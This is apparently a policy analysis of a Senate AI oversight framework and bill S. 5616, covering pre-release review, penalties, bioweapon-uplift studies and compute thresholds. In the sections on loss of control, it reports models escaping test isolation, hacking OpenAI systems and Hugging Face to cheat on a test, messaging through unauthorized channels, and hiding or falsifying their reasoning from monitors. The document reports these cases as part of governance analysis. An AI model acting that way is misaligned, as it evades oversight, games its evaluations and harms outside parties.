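The office might still have learned about some models early. The bill defined a developer to include a company that had taken steps to start a training run, and it let the secretary set dates for the required reports on red-teaming and security. An early date would have worked much like a notice, but the bill did not require the secretary to set one.

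### A test that developers run themselves

The Under Secretary would design an evaluation for the five risks, and each developer would run it on its own model. The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan called this a "take-home test". The bill requires the evaluation before release, although FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that it would come "before development".

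The developer would send its results to the Under Secretary, who would assess them with a standard scoring guide. This would spare the office from testing every model itself, which it would probably have been too small to do. The weakness is that the developer would decide how thoroughly to test. A team that spends two days trying to get around a model's safeguards will probably find fewer problems than one that spends two months. Detailed red-teaming standards could make testing more consistent. During a review, the Under Secretary could also demand more materials, but the bill would not expressly give the office access to the model itself.

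The bill would also judge a model only by the risk it adds, rather than by everything it can do. Baseline risk measures a person's ability to create one of the five threats "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". The evaluation would test for outputs that raise the risk above this level, and the office would then consider whether the developer's safeguards were sufficient.

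Suppose researchers ask 300 people with no training in biology to plan a laboratory procedure with a harmless microbe, chosen because the procedure is about as difficult as working with a dangerous one.

| Tools available to each group of 100 people | People with a workable plan |
|---|---|
| Books, search engines and older AI models | 6 |
| The same tools and the new model without safeguards | 21 |
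| The same tools and the new model with safeguards | 8 |

The baseline is 6 percent. The new model adds 15 percentage points without safeguards and 2 with them, although a 2-point difference between groups of 100 could easily be due to chance. The office would have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, and the bill sets no numerical threshold for that decision.

The bill also does not specify whose ability to measure. It refers only to "a person", although the senators had written in April about non-experts. The person's expertise matters because a model might help a beginner a great deal and an experienced chemist hardly at all, or it might give the chemist the one missing step that a beginner could not use.

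The baseline includes AI models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so it rises as those models improve, and a new frontier model then adds less beyond it. It never includes covered frontier models, even after their release. If one company has already published a model that is very helpful for making chemical weapons, a rival's equally capable model may add little real danger, but the office would still compare it with a world in which neither model existed. Although this may seem unfair to the rival, including released frontier models would arguably be worse, because one careless release could then be used to excuse every later one.

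### Review and prohibition

After receiving the results, the Under Secretary "may initiate a review" but does not have to. Any review would have to end within 90 days. If the Under Secretary found that the model still posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the office could prohibit its release. It would have to notify the developer within five days of finishing the review and explain the decision.

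The bill contains no "presumption of approval," although Hassan's office listed one among its features and FedScoop and the Center for AI Policy repeated the phrase. The bill does make release the default, since the oversight office has to act to stop a model, and perhaps this is what the sponsors meant. But a formal presumption would also determine what the office should do when a result is uncertain, which the bill does not specify.

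Dropping the tiers matters most for models of intermediate risk. The framework's oversight entity could have licensed the chemical-weapons model in the earlier example for vetted customers. Under the bill, the office could only prohibit or allow the release. The developer might have asked for another review with a narrower release plan, such as serving only drug companies, and the office might have accepted. But neither would have had clear rules for making that arrangement binding.

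The sponsors compared their review to the work of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. By law, a CFIUS review must end within 45 days of "the acceptance of written notice", and S. 5616 used the same phrase for its 90-day period. But CFIUS generally has 10 business days to accept a notice or comment on it, if the parties agree that the deal is one it can review. S. 5616 set no such limit, so the Under Secretary could have delayed the start of the 90 days by not accepting the notice.

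The senators also left out several of CFIUS's powers. The office would have had no express power to suspend a model or impose conditions on it, as CFIUS can with a deal. It also could have started a review only after receiving a developer's notice, whereas CFIUS can open one without being notified.

Companies would also have lost a protection they have under CFIUS, which can reopen a cleared deal only in limited circumstances. The bill sets no such limit for models that pass review, although it also does not clearly give the office power to reopen a case.

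### The longest path to a final answer

A developer whose model the office had prohibited could ask for a rereview, which the office would have to carry out within 90 days and treat as a priority. The developer could also appeal to the secretary of commerce, who would have another 90 days. If a developer used both and every official took the full time, the process would look like this:

| Step | Time allowed | Days since acceptance |
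|---|---|---|
| Office accepts the notice | No limit | 0 |
| First review | 90 days | 90 |
| Office reports the prohibition | 5 days | 95 |
| Developer requests a rereview | No limit; assumed immediate | 95 |
| Rereview | 90 days | 185 |
| Office reports the second result | 5 days | 190 |
| Developer appeals | No limit; assumed immediate | 190 |
| Secretary decides | 90 days | 280 |

That is a little over nine months, not counting any delay before the office accepts the notice or while the developer improves its model. The 3 × 10^26-operation model in the earlier example took 72 days to train. A CFIUS case takes at most 120 days after acceptance, even with a 15-day extension and a decision by the president.

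A developer could shorten the process by skipping the rereview and going directly to the secretary, who would have to answer by day 185. The developer could also prolong the process, because the bill does not limit the number of rereviews. The senators did not explain what would happen if the office missed a deadline. A missed deadline would not automatically decide the matter in the developer's favor, and the office might still be able to prohibit the model when it finished its review.

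### Penalties and money

Anyone who knowingly released a model that the office had prohibited could go to prison for up to 10 years. For any other violation, the Under Secretary would have to impose a fine of up to $1 million a day. The fines would apply to chip sellers, cloud companies and data center owners as well as developers. Only the prison sentence depends on whether the violator acted knowingly, although the Center for AI Policy described the fines as penalties for "known violations". The attorney general could also ask a federal court to enforce the law.

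These penalties are lighter for a developer that never notifies the office than for one that releases a model the office has prohibited. The office cannot start a review until it receives a notice, and it cannot prohibit a model it has not reviewed. A developer that releases a model without evaluating it or notifying the office therefore does not commit the crime that carries the prison sentence. It faces fines of up to $365 million over a full year, which might not deter one of the world's largest companies. A court order to withdraw the model would probably worry the company more, but it would come too late if the developer had published the weights.

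The bill would have authorized $50 million for the office but did not specify how many years the amount was meant to cover. Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate spending law.

### Gaps in the text

The bill's most serious gap is that it does not expressly stop a developer from releasing a model during the review. It bans the release of a model "that has been prohibited", and a model still under review has not been prohibited. A developer could send its results to the office and publish the weights the next day. If the office prohibited the model 90 days later, copies would already be all over the world.

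The senators surely did not intend this gap, since they called the process a "pre-deployment review". The secretary could have closed it by regulation, because the bill lets the secretary set timelines for the developer's duties. A rule requiring notice at least 100 days before release would have given the office time to act, but a future secretary could have chosen a much shorter period or none.

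A different problem is that the definition of "deploy" is ambiguous. It covers any action to release, sell or "otherwise provide access to" a model "outside the custody of the developer", but does not specify whether the model itself must leave the developer's custody. This matters when a company keeps a model on its own servers and lets customers use it over the internet. The bill probably covers such use, because the words about access would add little if the model had to leave. Still, a company facing a prohibition would have had a reason to argue the opposite, and one more sentence in the definition could have prevented the dispute. Neither reading covers use by the developer's own staff.

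The bill also would not have overridden state laws. A state could have kept or passed its own rules for frontier models, and a developer would have had to follow both the state and federal rules unless they conflicted.

The bill did not expressly give developers a right to sue if they lost an appeal to the secretary. They probably could have sued anyway, because federal law generally lets companies challenge an agency's final decisions. But the bill set no deadline for a court to rule and did not address whether a developer could release its model in the meantime.

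## The case for licensing the most advanced models

The four senators dropped the license between April and December 2024 but kept the reasoning behind it. The findings at the start of their December bill, S. 5616, repeat parts of the April letter almost word for word. The sponsors argued that advanced AI could let untrained people do what now takes specialists, and that no agency clearly had the power to stop a dangerous release. They also thought that a rule for only the largest models would leave nearly everyone else alone, and that Congress should act before an attack.

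### The sponsors' argument

Biological weapons are the clearest case. Gregory Allen told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in 2023 that the American bioweapons program of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained scientists. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the same steps with a handful of trained members, though its attempts failed. Gene editing has since become much cheaper. Jeff Alstott said at the same hearing that information had been the last barrier to biological weapons, whereas someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still needs fissile material.

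An AI model might lower that barrier in a way that a library cannot. Library users have to know what to look up and notice their own mistakes, whereas a good model can answer follow-up questions, explain why a step failed and suggest another.

It was already a crime to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Those laws punish the attacker but do not let officials block a model because of what others might do with it. Alstott wanted some part of government to be able to approve or block a model. Biden's order required only reports, so Romney had a point when he complained to Roll Call in June 2024 that the United States had taken no regulatory action to restrict the most serious dangers.

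The sponsors could also argue that their proposal was modest. Alstott, who had likened the review to the approval of rocket launches, said that regulators have no theory of what makes a rocket responsible and approve only launches that point away from people's houses. Similarly, a reviewer checking for four dangers would not need a general view of what makes AI good. Commerce later estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded similar thresholds, so a school using a chatbot or a startup training a small model would never have dealt with the oversight entity.

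Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, argued in a report quoted by Roll Call that Congress would almost certainly regulate too late if it waited for concrete harm. His reasons were that AI advances faster than Congress legislates, a new model's abilities are hard to predict, and models spread quickly once released. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, added that safety problems cost less to fix when developers find them early. This supports testing during training more than it supports a license at release, when the developer has already paid for the whole run.

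Allen reminded the senators that electricity was a safety disaster at first, and that companies and government agencies made it safe through deliberate effort. Those companies and agencies could learn from one fire at a time, but the sponsors worried that a country can't learn about pandemics this way.

The senators did not estimate the danger, but a made-up example illustrates the reasoning. Suppose releasing a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The expected cost is

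1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 additional deaths a year,

even though in nearly every year nothing happens. A review that delays a few companies by a few months might well be worth it. If the model doesn't change the chance of an attack, the review prevents nothing. So a great deal depends on how much AI actually helps an attacker.

### Who endorsed what

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people, gave the framework its fullest endorsement. In comments sent to Romney's office in May 2024, it called the framework "an excellent first step". It mainly asked for tests of whether a model might cause harm without a malicious user. It also wanted outside audits, because AI companies "should not be responsible for grading their own homework". In December, the senators instead let developers run the evaluation themselves.

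MIRI thinks there is a significant chance that advanced AI will threaten humanity's existence. Its support is therefore weak evidence that the framework would have persuaded people who are less worried about AI.

Two advocacy groups, the Center for AI Policy and Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the December bill, which did not require licenses. The Center for AI Policy said the bill would greatly improve security "at little or no cost to innovation", pointing to the 90-day limit on reviews, but it did not estimate the effect on innovation. It conceded that the bill had come too late to pass and called it a blueprint for 2025. The group did support licenses for general-purpose models like GPT-4 in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, which discusses the broader 2023 plan.

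Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill "a major step forward" and a bipartisan start for the next Congress. The bill's evaluation covered only the five weapons risks, but MacKenzie's announcement of Carson's endorsement, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, describes the bill more broadly, as addressing both misuse and "misalignment", meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

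Some AI companies had supported the general idea of licensing a year before the framework, in a different political mood. OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the Hawley–Blumenthal plan. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI still wanted a federal role in June 2026, when it proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

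### The studies behind the letter

For their claims about chemistry and biology, the senators cited work from four groups of researchers.

*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) describes a system built at Carnegie Mellon University that connected GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals and laboratory robots. The system planned and ran some ordinary chemical reactions. The researchers then asked it for 11 dangerous or illegal substances, including known chemical weapons. It offered a procedure for four and refused the other seven, mostly after looking them up. The refusals were unreliable, but the researchers did not test whether the procedures would work, or whether a person with a search engine could have found them as easily.

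*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) describes a classroom exercise run by Soice and colleagues from MIT, Harvard, SecureBio and SecureDNA. Students without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots would help someone cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens and outlined how a person might produce them. The exercise had no comparison group working without chatbots, and nobody tested the advice in a laboratory.

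The senators cited a written statement that Rocco Casagrande, executive chair of the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, prepared for the Senate's December 2023 forum. His opinion deserves some weight because Gryphon had tested the AI company Anthropic's chatbot for biological risks, but it is expert testimony rather than evidence from a controlled trial.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a controlled trial by RAND. Twelve teams of three researchers were each given one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult that wants a global catastrophe. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had an AI model. Three additional teams with different backgrounds all had AI. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for a biological attack.

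Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with 8 for biology and 2 for operations gets √(8 × 2) = 4, where an ordinary average would be 5. The lower score counts for more, which makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work.

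The researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without AI. The teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64, according to the training company AI CERTs. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. RAND wrote that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk".

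This is weaker reassurance than it may seem, because only four teams worked without AI. If the p-value comes from an ordinary comparison of averages, the result is consistent with any effect from AI lowering scores by about 1.2 points to raising them by about 0.8. Mouton and colleagues suspected that differences between the teams mattered much more than access to AI. Most teams also included someone with biology experience, so the trial provides little evidence about complete beginners. The models dated from summer 2023, and the researchers recommended monitoring later ones.

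The letter's claim that models "could produce outputs" useful to an attacker was true, but the senators left out the best experiment then available, which found that AI gave no measurable advantage over the internet. RAND published that result in its final report in January 2024, almost three months before the letter. The letter instead cites RAND's 2023 interim report, which found that AI could generate worrying text but left its practical effect to future research, according to the abstract copied in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*. The footnote in the U.S. Senate copy records a last visit to RAND's page on December 18, 2023, so the senators' staff may not have checked again.

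OpenAI reported a similar result from a larger trial that January in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It gave 50 biology experts and 50 students questions about the stages of making a biological threat, and let half of each group use GPT-4. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

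The evidence on other weapons was thinner. Matt Korda, who did the dirty-bomb study, acknowledged that the first answers he got contained information widely available online. On cyberattacks, the senators relied partly on predictions. FBI director Christopher Wray, for example, warned that AI would soon help attackers build more powerful tools, and his warning came true sooner than those about biology.

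### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the models had become much better at biology. Götting and colleagues (2025) wrote difficult questions about practical laboratory problems for the *Virology Capabilities Test* and gave virologists the ones closest to their specialties. The virologists averaged 22 percent, even with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 percent.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 percent on the scoring guide, while those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63 percent. The groups were small, but Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training, and released it with stronger safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution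 with its ChatGPT agent that July.

Working in a laboratory is harder than writing a plan. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. In this randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), about 5 percent of those with AI completed the main sequence, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so it could have been a modest hindrance or a large benefit. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the trial cannot rule out that newer models help more.

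AI-assisted cyberattacks have already claimed victims. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in that campaign, though the AI sometimes invented passwords or exaggerated what it had found. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists sophisticated offensive cyber capabilities among the national security threats that AI makes worse.

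These attacks were serious crimes, but they fell far short of the mass casualties in the senators' worst case. The attackers also mostly used known methods, which AI let them carry out faster and with fewer people.

Much less is public about chemical and nuclear weapons, partly because the relevant tests would require secret information. Mouton and colleagues used no classified material even for biology. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, to test its models and build a filter for dangerous conversations. No public evidence suggests that a chatbot has helped anyone come close to building a nuclear bomb, and the need for fissile material makes that unlikely.

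### From concern about the risk to review before release

Someone could accept all of this evidence and still doubt that a government license is the right response. Mouton and colleagues called only for monitoring, and in 2023 Dewey Murdick argued for measures such as DNA screening, which would work regardless of the tools an attacker used.

The argument for review before release is strongest for open models, because users can strip out their refusals and nobody can recall the weights. MIRI recommended treating any model meant for open release as though its developer had never trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Testing after release can't change the outcome, even if the chance that a given model is dangerous is small.

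The case for licensing before release is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Anthropic detected both of the 2025 hacking campaigns by monitoring how customers used its tool, then banned the accounts. A reviewer might well have approved the tool beforehand, because the attackers used much the same skills that programmers pay for. For cyber misuse, more evidence supports continued monitoring after release than a single decision before it.

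A license also requires a test that officials can trust. Participants in Anthropic's trial wrote much better plans with AI, while those in Active Site's trial could not reliably do better in the laboratory with it. The two trials used different tasks and models, so they do not contradict each other. But the framework had no rule for measuring risk, so an official could have used the first trial to justify holding a model back and the second to justify approving it.

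Companies have shown that they can test models before release and that the results sometimes change what they do. After testing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic strengthened the model's safeguards, though no law required it, and kept the weights on its own servers. The framework's oversight entity might have required much the same. The license would have mattered more for a developer that tested carelessly, or that got the same result as Anthropic and published the weights anyway.

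## Whether it covered the right risks, stages and models

The framework focused on threats from terrorists, criminals and hostile states, and its main check came when a model was released. MIRI liked the framework, but in its comment of May 17, 2024, it asked the senators to add loss of control, which means harm from an AI system that acts in ways neither its developers nor its users intended. It also asked for tests during training, outside audits, and a compute threshold that officials could change quickly.

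### Harm without a malicious user

MIRI argued that developers understand little of how their models work inside, so they cannot reliably predict what a model will do in a new situation. Its example was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023, although Microsoft had neither wanted nor expected this. The harm was minor, mostly because the chatbot could do little except talk. A more capable model that can act on its own could do much more damage if it were just as unpredictable.

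In MIRI's examples, a model might launch a cyberattack to get resources or information, copy its own weights to a less secure place, or manipulate its human operators. OpenAI and Anthropic had already committed voluntarily to testing for such behavior, so MIRI was partly asking the senators to make those commitments binding.

Whether release is the right stage for a check depends on the danger. A terrorist can't use a model's knowledge of chemical weapons until he has access to the model, so a check at release comes in time unless someone steals the weights first. A model that acts on its own can do harm before release, while its developer is still training or testing it.

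MIRI admitted that loss of control is harder to test for than misuse. Experts can test for misuse by picking the most dangerous tasks and seeing whether the model can do them, alone or with a non-expert. Testing for loss of control would require evaluators to discover everything the model can do, including things nobody thought to ask for. MIRI expected that developers would need significant new research before they could show that they understood and controlled their models. This makes licensing difficult, because an official cannot fairly refuse a license over a test that does not exist. MIRI saw the difficulty as a reason to start the research early.

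The sponsors' own text suggests how they might have replied to MIRI, though they did not give this answer themselves. They kept the scope narrow on purpose. In the release from Senator Jack Reed's office, Romney described the aim as "preventing foreign adversaries and bad actors from misusing advanced AI". A company can prepare for a review of four dangers, but a review of whether a model might someday misbehave could hold up almost any release. The framework would also have required the oversight entity to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks", in the wording of the AGORA copy, and Congress could then have widened the law to cover dangers the senators had missed.

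That would have been a fair reply in April 2024, when MIRI's main example was a rude chatbot. But the senators had seven months between MIRI's comment and S. 5616, and they made the limit firmer. The bill forbids the Under Secretary to require the evaluation for any risk outside the five on its list. The first study of new risks would have been due three years after enactment, so Congress might have waited until December 2027 even if the bill had become law the day it was introduced.

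The bill's definition of red-teaming includes a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" related to the five risks. The office could perhaps have used this to make developers test whether a model would attack other computers unprompted, but it could not have made them test whether a model would deceive its operators for some unrelated purpose.

### The July 2026 incident

Two years after MIRI's comment, something close to its first example happened. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, largely to find the test's answers and cheat. No person had directed them to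 attack anyone outside OpenAI. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta also reported that models had escaped their test environments, and the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests.

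Suppose the framework had been law by then, or S. 5616 had passed in December 2024 and the office had met its one-year deadlines. Suppose also that OpenAI's research model took more than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI has said only that the model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models.

| Duty | Under the framework | Under S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware reports | Yes, if a supplier sold or rented out the computing | Yes, but only the data center's location and owner |
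| Notice before training | Yes | No such duty |
| Safeguards or red-teaming during development | Yes, against cyber threats | Only if the bill covers internal models |
| Security standards | Yes, against leaks and theft | Only if the bill covers internal models |
| Evaluation before release | No, because there was no release | No, for the same reason |
| License or prohibition | No license needed | Nothing to prohibit |
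| Report of an incident | No such duty | No such duty |
| Government study of new risks | Yes, with no deadline | Yes, but possibly not until December 2027 |

The bill probably would not have covered the research model. It applies only to models "accessible to users in the United States", and a model that OpenAI kept for its own researchers hardly fits that phrase, unless employees count as users. The bill's definition of "deploy" also excludes internal use.

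The framework would have done somewhat better. The government would have known that OpenAI was training a frontier model, and OpenAI would have needed safeguards against cyber threats. The outline does not limit these threats to human attackers, so an official could have argued that a model's own attacks counted. But the break-in happened during a test for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. Any rule on safeguards would need an exception for such tests.

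Better isolation would have helped more. The framework's security standards were meant to stop leaks and theft, not to keep a model away from other people's computers. MIRI had asked for standards that dealt with both. It expected ordinary protections against theft to help at first, but warned that specialized security takes a long time to build and urged companies to start well before they needed it.

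OpenAI's account also supports MIRI's request for tests during training. In May, models began exchanging messages through unauthorized channels and reaching the internet. One team noticed some of this activity late that month, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the activity was. OpenAI later found that severe forms of unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. A required test partway through might have given the company several weeks' warning. But every test of a powerful model gives it another chance to escape, so a law that required more testing without better isolation could have made things worse.

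The case for outside audits is at least as good. OpenAI did not connect its models to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation the same day. The Decoder reported that METR has urged companies to log such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. Neither the framework nor S. 5616 would have required any of this. The bill's closest provision would have let the office set up ways to verify that developers were following the cybersecurity standards.

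### Models that stay inside the company

Like OpenAI with its research model, Anthropic kept a strong model unreleased. In August 2026, it had no plan to release an internal model that appeared to be stronger than Mythos, its top model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By November, both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and their employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, according to Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates.

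A license for release does not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, and it might encourage companies to keep more models in-house. A developer that expected a slow review could use its model internally and never apply. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a company using a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. They also worry about a model whose goals differ from its developer's. If the developer used it to build new models or monitor its own security, the problem could spread to everything the model worked on.

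Keeping a model inside the company reduces the risk of misuse, which was the senators' concern, because a company can vet its staff far more easily than it can vet the public. The framework's focus on release therefore made sense for misuse, but it makes much less sense for loss of control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

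An internal model can also be stolen, and its refusals then offer little protection, because a thief can remove them as easily as a user of an open model can. Even without the weights, users can sometimes word their prompts so that a model answers requests it would normally refuse, which is known as jailbreaking. MIRI thought that monitoring what users ask and what the model answers would work better than refusals, though not perfectly. The framework's evaluators would have looked for "sufficient safeguards", and a careless evaluator might have accepted refusals alone. S. 5616 was slightly better, because the official evaluation could also have covered the model's weights and the kinds of data used to train it.

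Internal models would be hard to review even with full access. Some of Mills's sources said the most advanced ones have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. An evaluator who relied on that reasoning could unknowingly approve a dangerous model.

Evaluators would have to do less under a duty to report than under a licensing system. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, includes reports on incidents and on the risks of internal use. Rules like these would probably have required OpenAI to tell the government about the July break-in, but only after it happened.

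### How the threshold aged

MIRI also expected the threshold of 10^26 operations to go out of date. Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, and MIRI put the rate at a halving about every eight months, meaning that a developer needs only half as much computing to reach the same capability. April 2024 to December 2026 is 32 months, or four halvings:

10^26 ÷ 2^4 = 6.25 × 10^24 operations.

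By this estimate, a developer in December 2026 would need about 6 × 10^24 operations to train a model that would have taken 10^26 when the senators published their framework. That is one-sixteenth of the computing that triggers a license.

The true rate could be quite different. MIRI took its figure from a study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who gave a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over 32 months, the equivalent of the 2024 threshold would therefore fall to between about 1 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 operations. Ho and colleagues also measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

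Training methods have also changed since then. Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training it learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and in post-training the developer shapes how it behaves and solves problems. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much computing as post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to improve models greatly by training them to reason step by step. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training computing to roughly a tenth without losing performance, though Epoch calls this a rough figure that varies by test.

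Suppose a developer trains a model with the older methods, using 10^26 operations for pre-training and 10^24 for post-training. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, just above the threshold. With the newer methods, the developer uses 10^25 operations for pre-training and the same 10^24 for post-training, a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The second model performs as well as the first but falls far below the threshold.

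Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4.5, and that GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025, very likely took less. OpenAI's o3, which scored about twice as high as virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems, used less than three times the computing of GPT-4. Epoch puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so o3 used less than about 6.3 × 10^25. On these estimates, neither GPT-5 nor o3 would have needed a license.

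The estimates are uncertain enough that some of these models might have needed one. Epoch's method of estimating compute from test scores was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch checked it. Its range for Claude Opus 4, the model that led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the threshold. An oversight entity would have had the developers' own numbers, but a company close to the threshold would have had a good reason to stay just under it.

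The framework's training-compute threshold also doesn't account for how much computing a model does once it is in use. The threshold would be the same whether a company ran one copy for a minute or a thousand copies for a week. Yet the same model often does better when it has more time to reason, and many copies working together can do more than one. OpenAI found that the July 2026 break-in was mainly the work of models using an extremely large amount of reasoning, and that by sharing discoveries they achieved more than any of them might have alone.

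### Too many models or too few

All this suggests lowering the threshold, as MIRI recommended. But the number of models above 10^26 is rising quickly, which is a reason to raise it. The first known model above the threshold was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch put its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. A later Epoch summary lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26, but developers often keep such figures private, so larger runs may well have gone unreported.

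The best available figure for late 2026 is a projection Epoch AI made in May 2025. Epoch expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

These projections probably understate a reviewer's workload. Epoch counts a model and the versions built on it as one, whereas S. 5616 also treats anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer. If 30 original models each had ten adapted versions intended for release, the office would receive 330 sets of results, most of them about small changes.

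Lowering the threshold to 6 × 10^24 would add many more models. Even above 10^25, Epoch had already identified 33 by mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A lower threshold would also catch older models that used more computing but were less capable, such as GPT-4 from 2023, which is well above the new line.

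The senators promised to regulate only the very largest models, but also to catch any general-purpose model that could help with a weapon of mass destruction. In 2024 a single compute threshold seemed to do both. By 2026, covering only the largest models would have required raising the threshold, while catching every model that could help with such a weapon would have required lowering it. The framework's regular re-evaluation would have let the oversight entity choose, but the senators did not indicate which promise should take priority. Under S. 5616, Congress would have had to make the choice.

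A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid the conflict, and MIRI hoped for one eventually, but officials could not yet apply it before training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a rule would reward developers for not looking for dangerous abilities, because undiscovered abilities would not trigger the law.

California lawmakers tried a partial fix in 2024 with SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. They used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but later added a requirement that the computing cost at least $100 million. This would keep small developers outside the bill's scope as chips get cheaper, but it would not extend the bill to efficient models like the one in the example above.

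### Covering companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. Their sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration. OpenAI would easily qualify, since Epoch reports that its projected 2025 spending on computing for research and development alone was about $9 billion.

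They think regulating AI is more like regulating banks than approving drugs, because a model's safety depends on how its developer monitors it, secures it and combines it with other systems. A regulator can approve a drug and expect it to stay the same, but a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank is badly managed. A rule for the whole company could also deal with dangers that have little to do with any particular model, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a secret training method.

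This approach would avoid several problems with the framework and the bill. It would cover a large developer whether or not the developer released its strongest model, so OpenAI could not have escaped the law in July 2026 by keeping its research model internal. It would also exempt a startup that made a small change to someone else's model. Officials would have fewer technical questions to settle. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should count the computing it used to generate artificial training data, or lost when a training run failed and had to restart.

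Spending can also be hard to measure. When Epoch estimated OpenAI's costs for 2024, the meaning of one reported item, "research compute amortization", was unclear. Epoch had to guess how many years OpenAI was spreading the cost over, and a different guess would have changed its total. A company might also divide its spending among affiliates, so a law would have to treat closely related firms as one, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest.

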